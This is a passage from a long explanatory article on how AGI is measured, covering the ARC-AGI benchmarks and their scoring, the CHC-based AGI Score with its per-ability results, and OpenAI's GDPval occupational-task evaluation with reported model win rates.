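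Chollet still wrote that o3 was not AGI. He said that passing the test had never been meant as proof of AGI, and that o3 failed some very easy puzzles. Even with the larger computing budget, it missed about 9% of the public evaluation set, which the foundation considered straightforward for people. He also thought o3's method was limited because its programs were written in English and could not be run and checked like computer code. It had to rely on another model's evaluation of them, which could be wrong in unfamiliar situations. It also depended on examples of reasoning that people had written and labelled, whereas DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned board games by playing against itself.

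His other reason was that early tests suggested o3 might score under 30% on the next version of the puzzles, even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person with no training would score over 95%.

### ARC-AGI-2

On 24 March 2025, ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2, which kept the grids and the examples but required more reasoning for each puzzle. A solver may have to apply several rules in order, or work out what a symbol in the grid stands for. In a harder version of the puzzle above, red might move towards blue only when a certain mark appears in the corner, and then change colour according to how many holes it has. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people, who took about 300 seconds on an average puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

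The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was not the one Chollet had tested. The released version scored about 3%, and GPT-5 scored about 10% that August. His forecast for o3 was therefore right by a wide margin, though the preview he tested would probably have scored higher with its full computing budget.

Scores rose quickly after that. ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best commercial model it had verified by the end of 2025 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with 37.6%. A system from the company Poetiq, which used Gemini 3 Pro and repeatedly revised its own answers, scored 54%. GPT-5.2 then reached 52.9%, and the LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argued that this was already higher than people had scored in the foundation's own tests. By spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored about 85%.

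Even so, the foundation's report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concludes that models still reason well only about subjects their training covers broadly. The later *ARC-AGI-3* report adds a second condition, an exact way to check answers during training. ARC puzzles now meet both conditions, because a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and check the solutions automatically. The foundation believes this happened with the first two versions, deliberately or not.

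The foundation contrasts this with human reasoning, which it says is not bound by domain knowledge. That seems too strong, since a chess master reasons much better about chess than about contract law. But people can usually make some progress in a domain entirely new to them, and the third version tests for this ability.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, consists of 135 small video games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing in the game explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player has to discover that one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to reproduce a pattern in the top left corner. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

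The designers banned letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. They also rejected levels that random key presses would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and then plan, whereas in a grid puzzle all the evidence is visible from the start.

The score depends on how many actions a player uses, because the foundation treats efficiency in actions as its measure of intelligence. For each level, let *h* be the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* the number the model used. The official scorer, which *VISTA* (2026) reproduces, gives the level a score of:

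S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A level that the model does not finish scores zero. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the model completed. The overall score is the average over all the games.

Squaring sharply lowers the score for inefficient play. Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions, and a model finishes the first four in 10, 20, 20 and 40 actions but never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 100%, 25%, 25%, 6.25% and 0%. The weighted average is (1 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0) / 15, or about 17%, although the model completed four of the five levels. For this reason, as The Decoder pointed out at the launch, scores on version 3 are not comparable with those on the first two versions.

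The foundation has already revised the scoring rules once. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could score above 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April the baseline became the median player among those who finished the level, and the maximum rose to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one unusually efficient or lucky human run should not set the standard, and that one poor level should not ruin the score of a player who did well on the rest. Scores rose only marginally under the new rules.

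The formula printed in the technical report six days later differs slightly from the scorer. It applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which would allow a level score of up to 132%, but the report's text and ARC Prize's current documentation both give a maximum of 115%. The difference affects only levels where a model beats the human baseline, which was rare in the spring of 2026.

momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a LessWrong comment, accused the foundation of choosing a metric that guarantees high scores for people and punishes anything less than human performance. The squaring does lower the scores of models that are nearly as good as people, and the ceiling hides how far a model surpasses them. But it cannot explain the scores below 1%. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so any level that a model finishes earns at least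 4%. A model that finished every level of every game, however clumsily, would therefore score at least 4% overall. The models at launch were mostly failing to finish levels.

### The scores in 2026

Models achieved these scores during 2026 in the foundation's standard setup, where a model carries only its own visible notes from one move to the next.

| Model | Reported | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
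| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% |

GPT-5.5 scored about 85% on one test of adapting to unfamiliar problems and less than 0.5% on the next. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 playing the games. Most often, the models identified what a key did but not what it was for. In the paint game, Opus had identified by its sixth move that one key rotated the container and another dipped it, but it never combined the two to copy the pattern.

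The models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Breakout and Frogger, and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply. This closely matches Chollet's 2024 claim that language models retrieve the nearest thing they have learned. In other cases a model won a level by luck and inferred the wrong rule. Opus finished the first level of one game with the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. It kept clicking in the second level, which required it to push objects into matching shapes.

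*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did better in July, scoring 7.78%. That was still a strange result for a model that had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in graph theory. OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the test's settings were partly responsible for the score.

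GPT-6 Astra effectively beat the test on 3 September. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when it could keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. In that setup it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, but found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

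Astra also invented a compact notation for each game, with symbols for object positions and planned sequences of moves. This looks much more like building new programs, which Chollet had said AI would need to do, than retrieving stored ones.

On 4 December ARC Prize announced the results of its yearly competition, which required entrants to publish their solutions and run their programs offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. The best entry on ARC-AGI-3, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, and the grand prize for that version remains unclaimed. Outside the competition's rules, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, again when it could keep its reasoning between moves.

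One of the smaller results may cast more doubt on the test. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is more than three times GPT-5's score, though not necessarily on the same puzzles. The small model can do almost nothing except these puzzles, so nobody would call it more general than GPT-5. Chollet could reply that its skill came from its developers' preparation rather than its own intelligence, a problem he warned about in 2019. If so, a score on ARC-AGI-2 cannot rank two systems by intelligence unless we also know how each was prepared.

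### Replacing the test

ARC Prize has twice introduced a harder version of its test after models made rapid progress on the previous one, and it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. People who think AGI has arrived can fairly ask whether any score would satisfy the foundation. In July, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, published in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, raised the possibility that the low scores on version 3 were a temporary artifact that would disappear once models had better memory. Within two months, a new model with better access to its own earlier reasoning had scored 99.9%.

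This complaint is older than ARC. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote that whenever a computer managed something new, critics said "that's not thinking." Chollet replied in 2019 that the critics had a point. Developers can build a system to do well at any task they know about, he argued, so only the ability to learn across a wide range of tasks can demonstrate intelligence. By the same reasoning, once a test's format is public and companies train on it, the test no longer measures how a system handles unfamiliar problems, and its designers need a new one.

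That justifies writing new questions but not raising the standard, and the standard has risen. A typical puzzle took people 30 seconds in the first version and 300 seconds in the second. In the third, a typical attempt at a game lasted over seven minutes, and the foundation accepted a game as solvable if two out of ten people completed it.

In 2024 Chollet set an end point for the series, writing that AGI will have arrived when creating tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI becomes "simply impossible". By that standard, replacing the benchmark is legitimate as long as each new version contains such tasks. The standard also explains why o3's result did not impress him more, since he already had puzzles for ARC-AGI-2 that he expected people to find easy and o3 to fail.

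The same criterion makes the foundation's position harder to defend after September 2026. The foundation said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, and noted that the games in ARC-AGI-3 have closed-ended rules and goals, unlike the real world. That is a reason to doubt that a perfect score proves AGI, but not an example of an easy task that Astra fails.

For its next test, the foundation is considering AI that improves itself and open-ended innovation, and Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 will require genuinely new ideas. Most people cannot improve an AI system or come up with an original idea on demand, so by Chollet's 2024 criterion, failing such a test would not count against a model being AGI. The designers may find inventive tasks that almost anyone can do, such as making up a children's game with two odd objects. Otherwise, ARC-AGI-4 will still measure something worthwhile, but it will be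 a test of AGI under a different definition.

It is also unclear how anyone could tell that the criterion had been met. *Levels of AGI* noted about its own grid that failure is much easier to show than success, and a designer who cannot think of an easy task that defeats a model may just lack imagination. A practical version would have to limit the search in advance. For example, several independent teams might get six months and full access to a model to find tasks that four out of five untrained adults can solve within ten minutes and the model cannot. If none of the teams found any, that would be good evidence that the model met the criterion, but not proof.

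Even then, someone would have to decide which tasks count. If physical tasks count, a language model fails on Chollet's 2019 example of broad ability, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and on Marcus's cooking task. If only on-screen tasks count, a system could meet the criterion and still fall short of the foundation's own definition of AGI, the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Learning surgery, for example, takes people years, so a search for tasks that humans find easy would not test it.

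In 2019 Chollet described general intelligence as a spectrum rather than something a system either has or lacks. In his view, it depends on the range of tasks and on how efficiently the system learns them. The time each version of his test lasted may fit that view better than any yes-or-no criterion. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before the o3 preview passed 85%. ARC-AGI-2 lasted a little over a year before GPT-5.5 reached about the same score, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted just over five months before Astra scored 99.9%. These times must have shortened partly because the tests became better known, since by 2025 all four leading American laboratories were reporting ARC scores and had every reason to work on the tests.

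## Partway to AGI: the case from tests of human cognition

ARC-AGI focuses on one mental ability, working out unfamiliar rules with little help. Psychologists who design intelligence tests recognise many others. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors used the psychologists' list of abilities to build a test for AGI, on which GPT-5 got a little over half marks. The co-authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio; the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt; Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped to develop the theory behind the list; and Gary Marcus, who had called it silly to claim that GPT-4 was an early AGI.

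### How psychologists sort mental abilities

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single general ability, called *g*, explains this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores across a set of tests. Much of the remaining variation also follows a pattern, which psychologists look for with a statistical method called factor analysis.

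Suppose that a thousand people take four tests, and a psychologist calculates how closely each pair of results goes together. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. These numbers are invented:

| | Vocabulary | General knowledge | Pattern puzzles | Number series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| General knowledge | 0.72 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.43 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.72 |
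| Number series | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 1 |

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that would produce such a table, and here two are enough. If vocabulary depends on the first with a strength of 0.9 and general knowledge with a strength of 0.8, their correlation should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Number series and pattern puzzles depend on the second in the same way. For a pair that spans the two groups, we also multiply by the correlation between the hidden quantities, which is 0.6. Vocabulary and pattern puzzles then get 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.43. The arithmetic doesn't identify the two quantities, so the psychologist looks at the tests and names them, perhaps "acquired knowledge" and "reasoning". The factor *g* describes the 0.6 correlation between them.

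In 1993 John Carroll published a survey of such analyses and arranged the results in three layers. Psychologists later merged his scheme with the earlier work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. The top layer is general intelligence, and the middle layer contains broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge and processing speed. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding a path through a maze or remembering a list of words.

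Test makers trust the scheme mainly because similar results keep turning up. Krakauer cites work in which independently built sets of tests produced general factors that correlated above 0.95, and notes that *g* predicts job performance, education and health. Since the late 1990s, almost all major intelligence tests that a clinician gives to one person at a time have followed CHC theory, openly or not. *Continual Learning*, a researcher's blog post, however, calls the theory a map of how test scores vary together, which doesn't explain why they do. Two tests may correlate because both draw on a single mental capacity or because they share many small processes.

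### The AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They adapt the broad abilities of CHC theory into a list of ten, each worth up to 10% of the AGI Score.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
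| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number from two days ago | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
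| Auditory processing | Transcribe a noisy recording | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much of a text as possible in one minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%. Its summary table listed five points for working memory, but the detailed scores added up to four. The project's website gives 57%.

The test has no fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task in words, with a few examples, and anyone can try the tasks on a model and judge the answers. Where a good public benchmark exists, they often add a pass mark on it, but they usually treat passing as necessary but not sufficient, because automatic tests tend to cover only part of the ability. Graders can use whatever evaluations are best at the time. Because companies sometimes train models on material very close to a known test, Hendrycks and colleagues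 advise graders to rephrase questions.

Most points depend on a pass mark, so a model can improve a lot without its score rising. To earn the two points for visual reasoning, a model must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks. One of them is a spatial reasoning test called SPACE. On part of that test, GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, and the human average was 88.9%, according to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). Adam Khoja is one of Hendrycks's co-authors. GPT-5 closed about 60% of the gap between GPT-4o and people on that part of the test, but it got no points for visual reasoning.

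Very high ability earns no extra points either. A model gets full marks for science if it earns the top grade in two of three subjects (physics, chemistry and biology) on the Advanced Placement exams that American secondary-school students take.

GPT-4 scored low largely because it was treated as a text model. Vision, hearing and the parts of working memory that involve images or sound make up 28 points, and GPT-4 earned none of them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as unable to perceive images, but OpenAI had designed it to accept them, so a version with image input might have earned a few. GPT-5 earned 12 of the 28 points, two-fifths of its lead over GPT-4.

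### On-the-spot reasoning, test by test

On-the-spot reasoning, which psychologists usually call fluid reasoning, is the ability to solve new problems that habit and memory can't solve alone. It accounts for the largest difference between the two models and overlaps with what ARC-AGI tests.

| Narrow ability | What the model has to do | Pass mark | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction (2 points) | Draw the conclusion that a set of statements guarantees | 86% on the benchmark LogiQA 2.0, the human level | 0 | 2 |
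| Induction (4 points) | Complete patterns in Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic intelligence test, in words and in pictures | In each format, 1 point for the 50th percentile of people and 2 for the 90th | 0 | 2 |
| Theory of mind (2 points) | Work out what a character in a story knows or believes | 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench, the human levels | 0 | 2 |
| Planning (1 point) | Find a sequence of steps that meets every condition | 90% on each of two benchmarks | 0 | 1 |
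| Adaptation (1 point) | Sort cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning | Fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | 0 | 0 |

In one deduction problem, Mark either went to the gym or visited his teacher last night. He would visit his teacher only if he had an appointment, and he had none. If he drove, he did not go to the gym. It follows that he went to the gym and did not drive. In a typical theory of mind question, Mary takes a can of mouldy crisps off a supermarket shelf and walks to the till, and the model has to infer that she doesn't know about the mould.

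The planning example is a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik, and a friend to meet in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The only direct flights connect London with each of the other two cities, so London must come in the middle, and Bucharest must come last because of the friend. The stays add up to 16 days, so each of the two travel days must count for both cities. The traveller is in Reykjavik from day 1 to day 7, in London from day 7 to day 10 and in Bucharest from day 10 to day 14.

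GPT-4 has a column of zeros, though it could solve some problems of these kinds. In 2023 it solved 34% of the block-stacking problems that Valmeekam and colleagues gave it. One of the two planning benchmarks here, from the same research group, also involves stacking blocks, and its pass mark is 90%. GPT-4's zero for the verbal version of Raven's matrices means only that it did worse than the median person.

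GPT-5 lost two points on the matrices and one on the card sorting. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models do worse than most people when the matrices are shown as images, but score 15 to 40 points higher, and beat most people, when the same puzzles are described in words. The two points GPT-5 earned on the matrices therefore probably both came from the verbal version. Khoja and Hiscott suspect that the models' reasoning is adequate but their perception is not. They mention an engineer who enlarged ARC-AGI puzzles without changing the logic and found that models did much worse, though a person would hardly notice the change.

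If they are right, GPT-5 lost reasoning points because of poor vision, which also lowered its scores for visual processing and working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities they test overlap and that some tasks draw on several of them. They think this reflects how intelligence works, but it also means that one weakness can lower the total score several times.

### Long-term memory and "capability contortions"

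Long-term memory storage is the only one of the ten abilities on which both models score zero. It is the ability to learn something new and still remember it days later. In one task, the tester teaches the AI a named, invented cipher and, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, asks the AI to use it to encrypt a message. In others, the AI must retell the main events of a 3,000-word story, redraw a circuit diagram, or remember a week later that the user has changed jobs.

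A good chatbot could do many of these things within one conversation, but the rules require the tester to ask in a new session, with external tools such as internet search switched off. Nothing a user typed could change the weights of GPT-4 and GPT-5, the internal settings fixed during training, so neither model could remember the cipher in the next session. Bubeck had complained that tests written for people don't check for abilities that everyone has, such as remembering yesterday. This test does check for that kind of memory, which counts for a tenth of the marks.

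Users may not notice the gap because developers have found ways around it. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions", in which a strength makes up for a serious weakness. The main one is a long context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. A programmer can put a whole codebase into the window, and the model then seems to know the project. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails for work that depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

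Their other example is connecting a model to a search engine. Without search, GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of very specific facts, and a model must do so on fewer than 5% to pass. Search reduces such errors, but in their view it hides two problems: the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no store of its own experiences to add to. They warn that anyone who mistakes these workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

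Burnell and colleagues, who prefer to test a whole system with its built-in tools, would probably count some of this as memory. They evaluate what a system can do, not how it does it. They add that outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest of a system, and that the human brain is also made up of connected modules.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. Hendrycks and colleagues are open to added parts, and suggest that long-term memory might come from a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. They object to current workarounds because these cost too much and break down over time. A tester could check this by letting a system keep notes and asking about the cipher after a week of unrelated work. If it succeeded at a reasonable cost, there would be little reason to deny it the points, though the rules are unclear about whether a built-in file of notes counts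 as an external tool.

An AI with full marks on these tasks might still not learn from experience in the usual sense. *Continual Learning* points out that a system could store and look up everything that has happened to it without getting any better at its work. The cipher task tests a little of this, since the AI has to apply what it learned, but most of the tasks test only recall.

### Whether a human scheme fits machines

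A psychologist can judge someone's mathematical ability from a fairly short test because a person who can solve its problems can usually solve similar ones. Several studies have examined whether the same is true of AI models.

Krakauer treated 39 models as test-takers and 14 benchmarks as tests. Nineteen models had results on all five core benchmarks, and among these one component explained 90% of the variation, far more than in people. Some of this is because newer models are better at everything, and the figure fell to 77% once he removed the trend over time. On a set of four benchmarks, one component explained 92% of the variation for models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% for models released after reasoning models arrived, a group of only four. Krakauer treats most of his results as provisional. The core benchmarks all tested knowledge, mathematics, science or code, so the results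 can't establish whether memory or hearing correlates with those abilities.

The smaller groupings fit CHC theory less well. After Krakauer removed the general component, competition mathematics grouped with doctoral-level science questions, and school arithmetic grouped with writing code. The AGI Score puts both kinds of mathematics under one ability.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 models with people on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. It grouped the tasks by the abilities they are supposed to share, but these groups did not predict reliably better than random groups of the same size. One task was the n-back test, in which people follow a sequence and report when an item matches the one a set number of steps earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues use a harder version of this test for one of their working memory points. In *CogBattery*, the models, like people,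 responded wrongly to near-matches more often than to other items, but they also raised far more false alarms than people did on ordinary items. The study tested only models that anyone can download, so the results may not hold for the leading commercial ones.

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further and asks whether applying CHC theory to a machine is a category error. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for caution in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* They gave 17 models human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and the scores did not match the models' behavior in later tasks. But this result is only weak evidence about the AGI Score, because models describe their attitudes in a questionnaire, whereas in an ability test they do the thing being measured.

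Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They note that reasoning tests strongly predict people's other abilities but may not do so for AI, so they weight all ten abilities equally. They take the list of abilities from CHC theory without assuming that the abilities are linked in machines as they are in people. The list can fairly describe what an educated adult can do even if a model's skills cluster differently. The objection applies more strongly to the individual tests, because a few sample tasks tell us less about a model's untested skills than about a person's.

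The list may also have gaps. Factor analysis works on differences between people, so it can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree, and a machine might lack such an ability. Burnell and colleagues say that the AGI Score and other existing tests fail to cover the full breadth of human cognition. Their own ten faculties include attention, metacognition and social cognition, which the AGI Score doesn't treat as separate abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues had already addressed social skills by placing empathy under common sense, reading faces under vision, and theory of mind under reasoning.

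### Weights, grading and the total

Weighting the ten abilities equally gives the narrow skills within them very unequal weights. Transcribing speech is worth four points, while planning is worth one. GPT-5 got all four points for transcription, but a program that could only transcribe speech could have got them too. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their weights are one choice among many reasonable ones, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) averages the same ten scores in a way that penalises weak abilities more.

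Hand grading makes the score hard to check. *Continual Learning* notes that Hendrycks and colleagues give little detail on how they scored individual abilities. Their sets of Raven's matrices are private, which keeps them out of training data but also stops outsiders from repeating the test. They answer that the descriptions are clear enough for people to grade models themselves and judge whether other people's grades are reasonable. This is fair for transcription or arithmetic, but two graders could easily disagree about whether a synthetic voice sounds natural, a judgment worth two points.

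Burnell and colleagues also criticize the lack of robust comparisons with people. Some pass marks come from measured human performance, such as the 86% for deduction, but others are round numbers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* praises the choice of a well-educated adult as a precise reference group, but finds it unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough. A model that answers every question perfectly but never acts unprompted might therefore count as AGI or might not.

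Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". The two are hard to separate consistently. Understanding speech in a noisy pub depends partly on good hearing, and the speed tests include reaction times and drawing circles with a mouse, though a virtual mouse is allowed.

*A Definition of AGI* warns against relying on the total score. An AI could score 90% with zero for long-term memory storage, and the paper says that a kind of amnesia would then severely limit it. The paper compares a mind to an engine, which its weakest parts hold back. Adding up the scores doesn't fit this comparison, because in a sum a strong part makes up for a weak one. The paper recommends publishing the whole profile alongside the total. Most readers will still have seen the result as a single number, and Khoja and Hiscott's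 own article opens by saying that the framework "suggests we're already halfway to AGI."

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Later models would probably score higher. For example, GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which the paper relates to its card-sorting task. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd guessed in 2026 that GPT-5.4 with good software around it would beat GPT-5, especially on memory, but would not reach 100% on every ability. He doubts that 100% would be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to benchmark. He notes that models are worse than almost everyone at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and nothing in the ten abilities tests that directly.

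## Close to human experts: the case from occupational tasks

Todd's bathroom example would count under OpenAI's definition of AGI because people get paid to organise contractors. The company's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To apply this definition, a tester needs to know what work people do and what it is worth. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database breaks each occupation into tasks, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports how many people do each job and what they earn. A tester can pick the occupations with the highest total wages and compare a model's work with that of people who do those jobs.

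The charter doesn't specify whether "most" means most tasks, most jobs or most of the economic value, or whether a system without a body could qualify. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) suggests that physical tasks take up between a third and a half of American working hours. A system confined to a computer would then have to outperform people in at least three-quarters of the remaining hours to cover half of the total.

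### Exposure studies

Before anyone tested models on a broad sample of occupations, researchers estimated how much work the models might affect. The best-known estimate is from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues. Human raters and GPT-4 read task descriptions from O*NET and judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. The paper calls such tasks "exposed" and counts separately those that would also need new software built around the model. Eloundou and her colleagues concluded that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half.

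The percentages come from raters who judged written descriptions of tasks, and no model attempted the tasks. The threshold concerns how much AI helps a worker, not whether it can replace one. An accountant whose tasks are all exposed might work twice as fast and still do half of the work. The percentages therefore don't show the share of work that AI can do, and a high exposure figure is compatible with a model that can't finish any task alone.

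Later studies use "exposure" differently. Anthropic bases its robot index on how well robots perform job tasks today, and finds that about 80% of tasks, weighted by working time, are exposed to robots or language models. Yet robots are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of tasks, so even an exposure score based on what machines can do is a poor guide to what employers will use them for.

### How GDPval works

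In September 2025 OpenAI published *GDPval*, a test in which models produce the work themselves. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector they took the occupations with the highest total wages, provided that GPT-4o classified at least 60% of the tasks as digital. The 44 chosen occupations together earn $3 trillion a year and include lawyers, accountants, registered nurses, private detectives and police supervisors.

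Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. A task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the finished product the expert made. Other professionals reviewed each task about five times on average, partly to check that someone else in the occupation could complete it with the information supplied. The published scores come from a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. Half of these took an expert five hours or more.

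Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 poster on *GDPval* prints one request in full. The model plays a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, where new and prospective members can stay on the property while they buy or build a home. It has to write an official procedure for booking those stays, as a branded PDF that the concierge team can print or read on screen. The request comes with one file listing the steps and another containing the screenshots. The model has to be careful, since a missing step or a misplaced screenshot would confuse the staff. But the expert has already found out how the booking system works and taken the screenshots, so the remaining work is mostly writing and layout.

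Graders from the same occupation then compare the unlabeled AI and expert products and rank them or call a tie. A comparison takes over an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on each task and had three experts grade each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes referred to itself by name.

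Human experts agreed on which of two pieces of work was better 71% of the time, by a measure that gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Two graders who each picked a winner by tossing a coin would score 50%. If the disagreement is mostly noise, it pulls every model's score towards the middle, making weak models look better and strong models look worse than they are.

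### The scores

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the original test. Graders judged 47.6% of its products as good as the expert's or better, which is the main basis for the claim that AI was close to human experts in 2025. Patwardhan and colleagues report 39.0% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for GPT-4o, so the rate roughly tripled in the 15 months between those two models. They define these two figures as the share of tasks where the AI's work was better, without mentioning ties, so Claude's lead may be smaller than it appears.

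Claude did best on every type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Graders liked the look of Claude's documents and slides, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, but a prompt telling it to inspect its own pages eliminated them. Some of Claude's lead therefore came from presentation, though clients may reasonably care about such flaws.

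Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 products that had lost to a human's. The most common rating was that the work was acceptable but the human's was better. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the second expert thought the AI's work was better. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, experts would have considered roughly 18% of its products unfit for use. By that more lenient standard, GPT-5 did usable work on about four-fifths of the tasks.

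Scores rose quickly after that. Patwardhan and colleagues' poster for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference reports that the top model won or tied roughly 74% of the time and that several models scored above 50%, which it treats as parity. That threshold slightly favours the AI when ties count as successes for it. If two equally good experts tied on a fifth of their tasks, each would win or tie 60% of the time. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported win-or-tie rates above 60% for three models, with 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

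Matching an expert who works alone is also easier than matching one who uses AI. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) found in *Joules-to-GDP* that the open model GLM 5.2 matched experts who used AI about half as often as it matched unaided experts, though an AI did the judging.

### What a win saves

The charter asks for "highly autonomous" systems, and a win rate doesn't show how much human work is left. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that models finish GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts, but this counts only the time and cost of running the model. Patwardhan and colleagues worked out a more realistic case, where a professional lets the model try once, checks the result, and does the whole task personally if it isn't good enough:

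expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time

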